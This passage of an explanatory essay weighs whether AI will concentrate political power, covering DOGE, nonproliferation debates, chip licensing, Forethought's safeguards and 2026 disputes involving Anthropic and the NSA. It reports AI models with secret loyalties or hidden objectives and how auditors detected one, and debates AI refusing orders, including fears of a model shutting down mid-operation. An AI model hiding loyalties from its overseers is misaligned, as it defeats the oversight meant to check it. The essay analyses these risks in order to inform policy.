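Leaders can also order adoption instead of waiting for it. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's project to shrink the US federal government, used language models and AI agents for various open-ended tasks. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi write that it often did so very badly. One of the two asked someone close to DOGE whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government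 would then have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell argues that the underlying dispute is about whom officials should answer to. Under the thinking behind DOGE, they should answer mainly to the people at the top, while other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks. DOGE is at least a partial counterexample. Its poor results fit their view that hasty adoption works badly. But they rely largely on market forces to discourage such haste, and a ruler who values obedience above good service can tolerate many mistakes.

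### Whether software could replace officials

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could give a ruler a bureaucracy without people. In their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, they criticise the idea that a bureaucracy only passes orders down a chain, losing something at every link. Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote that managers would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask how high. He connected this to the theory of the "unitary executive", under which the president's constitutional powers are absolute, and suggested that AI might make such an executive more achievable than anyone had imagined.

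Farrell and Shalizi respond that officials do far more than carry out orders. They constantly choose between goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era US jobs agency, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. A computer can optimise only after someone has decided how much each goal counts, and that decision is political. Officials also coordinate with colleagues through many small adjustments that no superior has ordered.

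AI also might not give a ruler an accurate picture of what is going on. Chinese provincial officials have manipulated the statistics that their superiors use to judge them, and Farrell and Shalizi expect similar manipulation of the documents used to produce an AI's reports. In dictatorships, repression also discourages the open dissent from which a model could learn to predict unrest. Farrell and Shalizi accept, however, that AI might strengthen central officials, and say that nobody really knows whether it will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarian rule.

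Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that it would be hard to govern *well* with AI, but their case is less reassuring about whether a ruler could govern badly and stay in power. In Maoist China, one of their own examples, exaggerated harvest figures led the central authorities to take too much grain and more than 30 million people starved, yet the Communist Party remained in power. A coup also demands much less than a working civil service does, and software that handles trade-offs badly could still follow orders perfectly.

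### Losing the checks without a coup

Rose Hadshar, one of the Forethought researchers behind the report on AI-enabled coups, thinks power could become extremely concentrated without any dramatic seizure. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she argued that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and may not work at AI speeds. She expects AI to make it possible to stage a coup or run a company like Amazon without the cooperation of many people.

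She asks listeners to imagine that some companies suddenly become ten or a hundred times larger, with tireless AI workers, while others stay the same size. The larger companies use their advantage to strike deals and turn public opinion against their rivals, without needing robot armies. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but small groups choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Unemployed voters support whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

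Hadshar says she would not be very worried about *extreme* concentration of power if AI stayed at its 2025 level. Her scenario depends on AI eventually being able to do most or all human work. Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is a partial reply. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, so human labour should keep some value and workers should keep some bargaining power. If that continues, ordinary people will not lose their leverage all at once.

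Slow diffusion could, however, make another part of Hadshar's scenario worse. Courts, legislatures and newspapers may take decades to adopt AI, while the companies that build it can use it immediately. The longer these institutions took, the further they would fall behind the companies they are meant to check. One remedy that interests her is making sure several branches of government have access to the best AI systems.

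### Reform without losing the power to refuse

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan value institutions as a source of stability but also want serious reform. In announcing their new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), Kapoor and colleagues wrote that AI could bring broad benefits and that alignment should be only one of many defences. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck and with those who treat existing institutions as fixed. They see identifying a bottleneck as a first step. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, the next step is to ask how to test drugs faster.

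This attitude makes sense for medicine, but some bottlenecks protect against a seizure of power. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that decades of accumulated "veto points" have weakened the US government's ability to prepare for AI's dangers. A veto point is a stage at which someone can block a decision, as at each of the sixteen decisions in the example above. Speeding up a drug trial would not make a coup easier, but letting a single office buy, test and deploy armed robots would, even if it saved years of paperwork. Reformers could instead set a deadline for each decision and leave the decision with people whom the head of government cannot easily dismiss.

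## Whether restricting advanced AI would itself concentrate power

Spreading decisions across a government offers little protection against a seizure of power if only one or two organisations have advanced AI. But many proposals for making AI safer would reduce the number of organisations that have it, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "nonproliferation" for proposals to restrict advanced AI. Their examples, in Part IV of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, include export controls on hardware, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They favour resilience instead, a term they take from Marchant and Stevens. For AI, this means making a shock, such as the theft of a dangerous model, less likely to cause harm, and limiting any harm that still occurs.

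Narayanan and Kapoor also say that supporters of nonproliferation and resilience take opposite views of who should have control. They rank the candidates from most to least centralised: governments, model developers, application developers, deployers (the organisations that put a product to use) and end users. Supporters of nonproliferation want control to be as centralised as possible, while supporters of resilience usually want it to be as decentralised as possible. To counter phishing, for example, a developer might train its model to refuse to write suspicious emails, or an employer might filter incoming emails. A developer that stops customers from modifying its model is practising nonproliferation in this sense, even if no law requires it to.

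### How restrictions could concentrate power

Licences and bans leave fewer organisations with advanced AI, and those that remain face less competition. Keeping the number low gets harder over time because the methods for building capable models are widely known, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost of matching any given model. A government that wants to keep a capability scarce must therefore monitor smaller and smaller data centres, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect its enforcement to become increasingly draconian.

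Having few suppliers also creates single points of failure. If thousands of products use the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leaked model would do more damage in a society that had relied on keeping it secret and neglected its other defences. Outside researchers would be less able to find problems, because only staff at the few licensed companies would have deep access to the models.

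Narayanan and Kapoor accept that central control makes sense against an uncontrollable superintelligence. But they worry more about people using AI for their own ends, and central control increases that danger because it gives more power to whoever is at the centre.

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent. A market with ten developers of equal share would have an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. If a licensing system left only three developers with equal shares, the index would rise to 3 × (100/3)² ≈ 3,333. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

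The index does not measure political power. It is based on sales, so it leaves out models that companies keep for themselves, the kind a plotter would most want. It also leaves out who has authority over the firms. Ten developers who all needed an annual licence from the same official would still score 1,000, even though that official could pressure them all. Three developers that answered to independent courts and a watchful legislature might be much less dangerous.

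### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called the essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI he had seen, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He suggested that if AI became dangerous enough, the government might need "extraordinary" regulations to stop companies from selling it.

Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute reply proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

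- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harms that people anticipate but nobody has demonstrated.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order.

They treat these as matters of degree. An intervention needs a stronger justification the more of them it has.

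Kapoor and Narayanan mainly compare AI with nuclear weapons and encryption. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck. The US government tried to restrict encryption through export controls, proposals for built-in government access and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

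The encryption case shows that a government can badly misjudge the harm a restriction would do. It is a weaker guide to restricting models that could help someone design a pathogen, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge a case on the other side, in which terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to greater FBI surveillance and Americans accepted it.

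Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on practical grounds that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If nonproliferation gains only a few months, they would rather put the effort into preparing for when everyone has the capability. But they do not reject every restriction. They describe export controls on chips as a "modest intervention" and think that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also support transparency and auditing requirements, and legal protection for safety researchers.

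### A proposal to treat chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that advanced AI does have a physical bottleneck, the chips it runs on. It proposes that governments treat these chips as they treat enriched uranium, because few companies can make them and the amount of computing power largely determines what a model can do. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

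Under their proposal, anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence naming the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would check that the chips were where the owners said they were, using tamper-evident cameras to help. The chips could report their approximate location and shut down if someone moved them to an unauthorised country. Companies would protect their models against theft by terrorists and disloyal employees, and verify the identity of customers who wanted access to dangerous capabilities. Countries would also agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

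This is nonproliferation, but a narrower kind than Narayanan and Kapoor fear most. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states, and do not propose reducing the number of leading developers. They would rather make developers partly liable for serious misuse than license them, because few government agencies have the expertise to keep up with the best safety practices. They also reject a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they expect China would sabotage or attack. Chip licensing would still give officials a detailed record of who had computing power and a way to deny access to it. Officials could use these tools against terrorists, but a dishonest government could also use them against its opponents.

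Both sides are partly right about the bottleneck. Forethought's researchers cite estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models rises 2.5 times a year, while the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance falls to a third each year. Suppose the most advanced models cost $1 billion to train today, and that a dangerous capability requires the same spending. At those rates, and with no change in the price of computing, the capability would cost about $37 million after three years, when the most advanced models would cost about $16 billion. Controls on chips could therefore keep rogue groups from training the most advanced models for a long time, but keeping them from a particular capability would require tracking ever smaller purchases.

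### Can unenforceable restrictions concentrate power?

Narayanan and Kapoor say both that nonproliferation is infeasible and that it would concentrate power. These claims seem to conflict, because if anyone can obtain a nearly equivalent model within months, three licensed companies would have little advantage over others.

Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently claim that restricting advanced AI is infeasible and that it would concentrate power if the restrictions work on some people and not on others. Smugglers and foreign governments can ignore a licensing law, but a university or a small company cannot. The law could then remove legitimate competitors without stopping its intended targets. Officials would also keep their new powers to inspect and forbid even if the policy failed. But the less feasible the restrictions are, the less they would concentrate AI capability, and the more Narayanan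 and Kapoor's case depends on the danger of giving officials too much legal authority.

Power may also become concentrated without any restrictions. Forethought's researchers compare advanced AI to a natural monopoly, because developing a model costs a huge amount and serving another customer costs little. They acknowledge that, in one dataset, only four groups developed the costliest models between 2000 and 2020, while more than twenty did after 2020. They still expect rising costs to matter more.

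Open-weight models only partly solve this problem because downloading a model does not provide the computers to run it. When OpenAI gave its o1 model more computing time on a mathematics test, the model's score rose from about 20% to about 80%. A company that can run a million copies of a model has a large advantage over a newspaper that can run ten copies of the same model. A fair judgement of a licensing law therefore has to compare the concentration of power under the law with the concentration that would happen without it, not with a world of ten equal developers.

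### When a lead of months is enough

The claim that open models are only months behind is based on comparing them with models that companies have released. For a coup, the relevant gap is between the best model inside a company and the models everyone else has. The company may have been using its best model for months before releasing it.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the speed of progress. Forethought's report cites an estimated 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress at recent rates in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated, which is nine times the usual speed. A rival four months behind would then be three years behind in capability, roughly the distance between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. At the 1.7-fold pace that the AI Futures Project inferred in November 2026, a four-month lead would equal only about seven months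 of ordinary progress.

A lead of months is therefore unlikely to be decisive at the current pace, but it could be if companies fully automate research. In that case Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedy would also fail, because open models would still be four months behind and opponents of a coup would need access to the leading system.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that promoting competition through open releases, which would help if AI is normal technology, might also make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a government that changed its mind could only stop later releases. A concentration of power may be equally hard to reverse, since whoever gained it would have the means to resist giving it up.

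### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought's researchers recommend different degrees of sharing for different capabilities, rather than releasing everything or restricting the best systems to a few people. They consider access by only one actor the worst case. They think AI that is good at strategy should usually be widely available. Developers should give AI with strong hacking skills first to people who secure critical systems, with several parties supervising. Weapons research should stay restricted, but more than one branch of government should oversee it.

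They also want armies to use AI from several independent projects, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI could not compromise every weapon. This would not help if all the suppliers had used the same company's AI to design their products. Auditors should look for hidden loyalties, which requires deep access. In one experiment with a model that had a hidden objective, teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Other proposed rules would forbid using government AI for partisan ends and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup.

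Narayanan and Kapoor also want much of this, including transparency, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and several regulators instead of one. The clearest disagreement is over whether AI systems should refuse orders. Forethought's researchers want military AI to refuse an illegal order even when a commander insists that it is legal. Narayanan and Kapoor regard leaving safety decisions to a model as a form of nonproliferation, because the developer's central policy then overrides the judgement of the people using it. This is a good objection when the user is an ordinary customer, but it is much weaker when the user is a general with a robot army, because the robots have replaced soldiers who might have refused.

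### One project or several

A single national project would be the most extreme form of concentration. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that centralising the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. The paper stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

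The researchers see advantages in a single project. Western companies would no longer race each other and neglect safety, and the government could help protect the models from theft. But China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the models. A single project would also have no competitors able to expose its misconduct, less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and closer ties to the president. Its designers could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. They consider such checks less reliable than competition, because a government can reverse them more easily than a company can ignore its rivals.

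The 2025 report on coups adds that nobody outside a project with a large lead would know enough to audit it. It recommends avoiding centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, and building in protections against a coup if centralisation does happen. Opinion within Forethought varies, however. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project shared between countries, while listing concentration of power among the main worries.

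Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about a single project is thus close to that of people who take superintelligence much more seriously. The two groups disagree mainly about restrictions that would leave several developers in place.

### Three cases from 2026

The US government's dispute with Anthropic is the best test of what officials might do with more authority over AI companies. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, after the company refused to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using the company's products. According to DW, Lin said the government was free not to buy from Anthropic but seemed to be punishing the company for public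 criticism.

Lin made a final ruling against one designation in August, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

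Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as a worrying example of government control. It supports their fear of official discretion, especially since the disputed uses, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, are among the most useful for a coup. But the designation was not a nonproliferation policy, because it did not limit who could build or own advanced AI. It also shows a problem with buying from several suppliers, which protects a government from a disloyal supplier but lets a leader whom one supplier has refused turn to another. Refusals would prevent a coup only if every capable supplier refused, or if the law imposed the same limits on everyone.

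Anthropic itself restricts access to Claude Mythos. In November 2026 it announced that anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model. This resembles Forethought's advice to give hacking capabilities to defenders first. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan had called Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic scheme to give selected defenders access to Mythos, important but insufficient. Vetting gives many more organisations the capability than secrecy would, so it may reduce the danger of exclusive access. But Anthropic chooses who qualifies, and a legislature or newspaper that wanted to investigate an abuse of power would not obviously belong to either eligible group.

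The third case most resembles the old dispute about encryption. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their AI had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure without slowing research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

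Publishing the weaknesses immediately could help criminals, so some delay is reasonable. But if only a few officials knew how to break a widely used form of encryption, they could read their opponents' messages and perhaps enter military systems. The companies can decline the request, so it is much weaker than a law, and it had not given the NSA exclusive control by 5 December. A time limit on secrecy, with oversight by legislators from more than one party, would let defenders repair the weaknesses without letting the NSA alone decide who may know about them.
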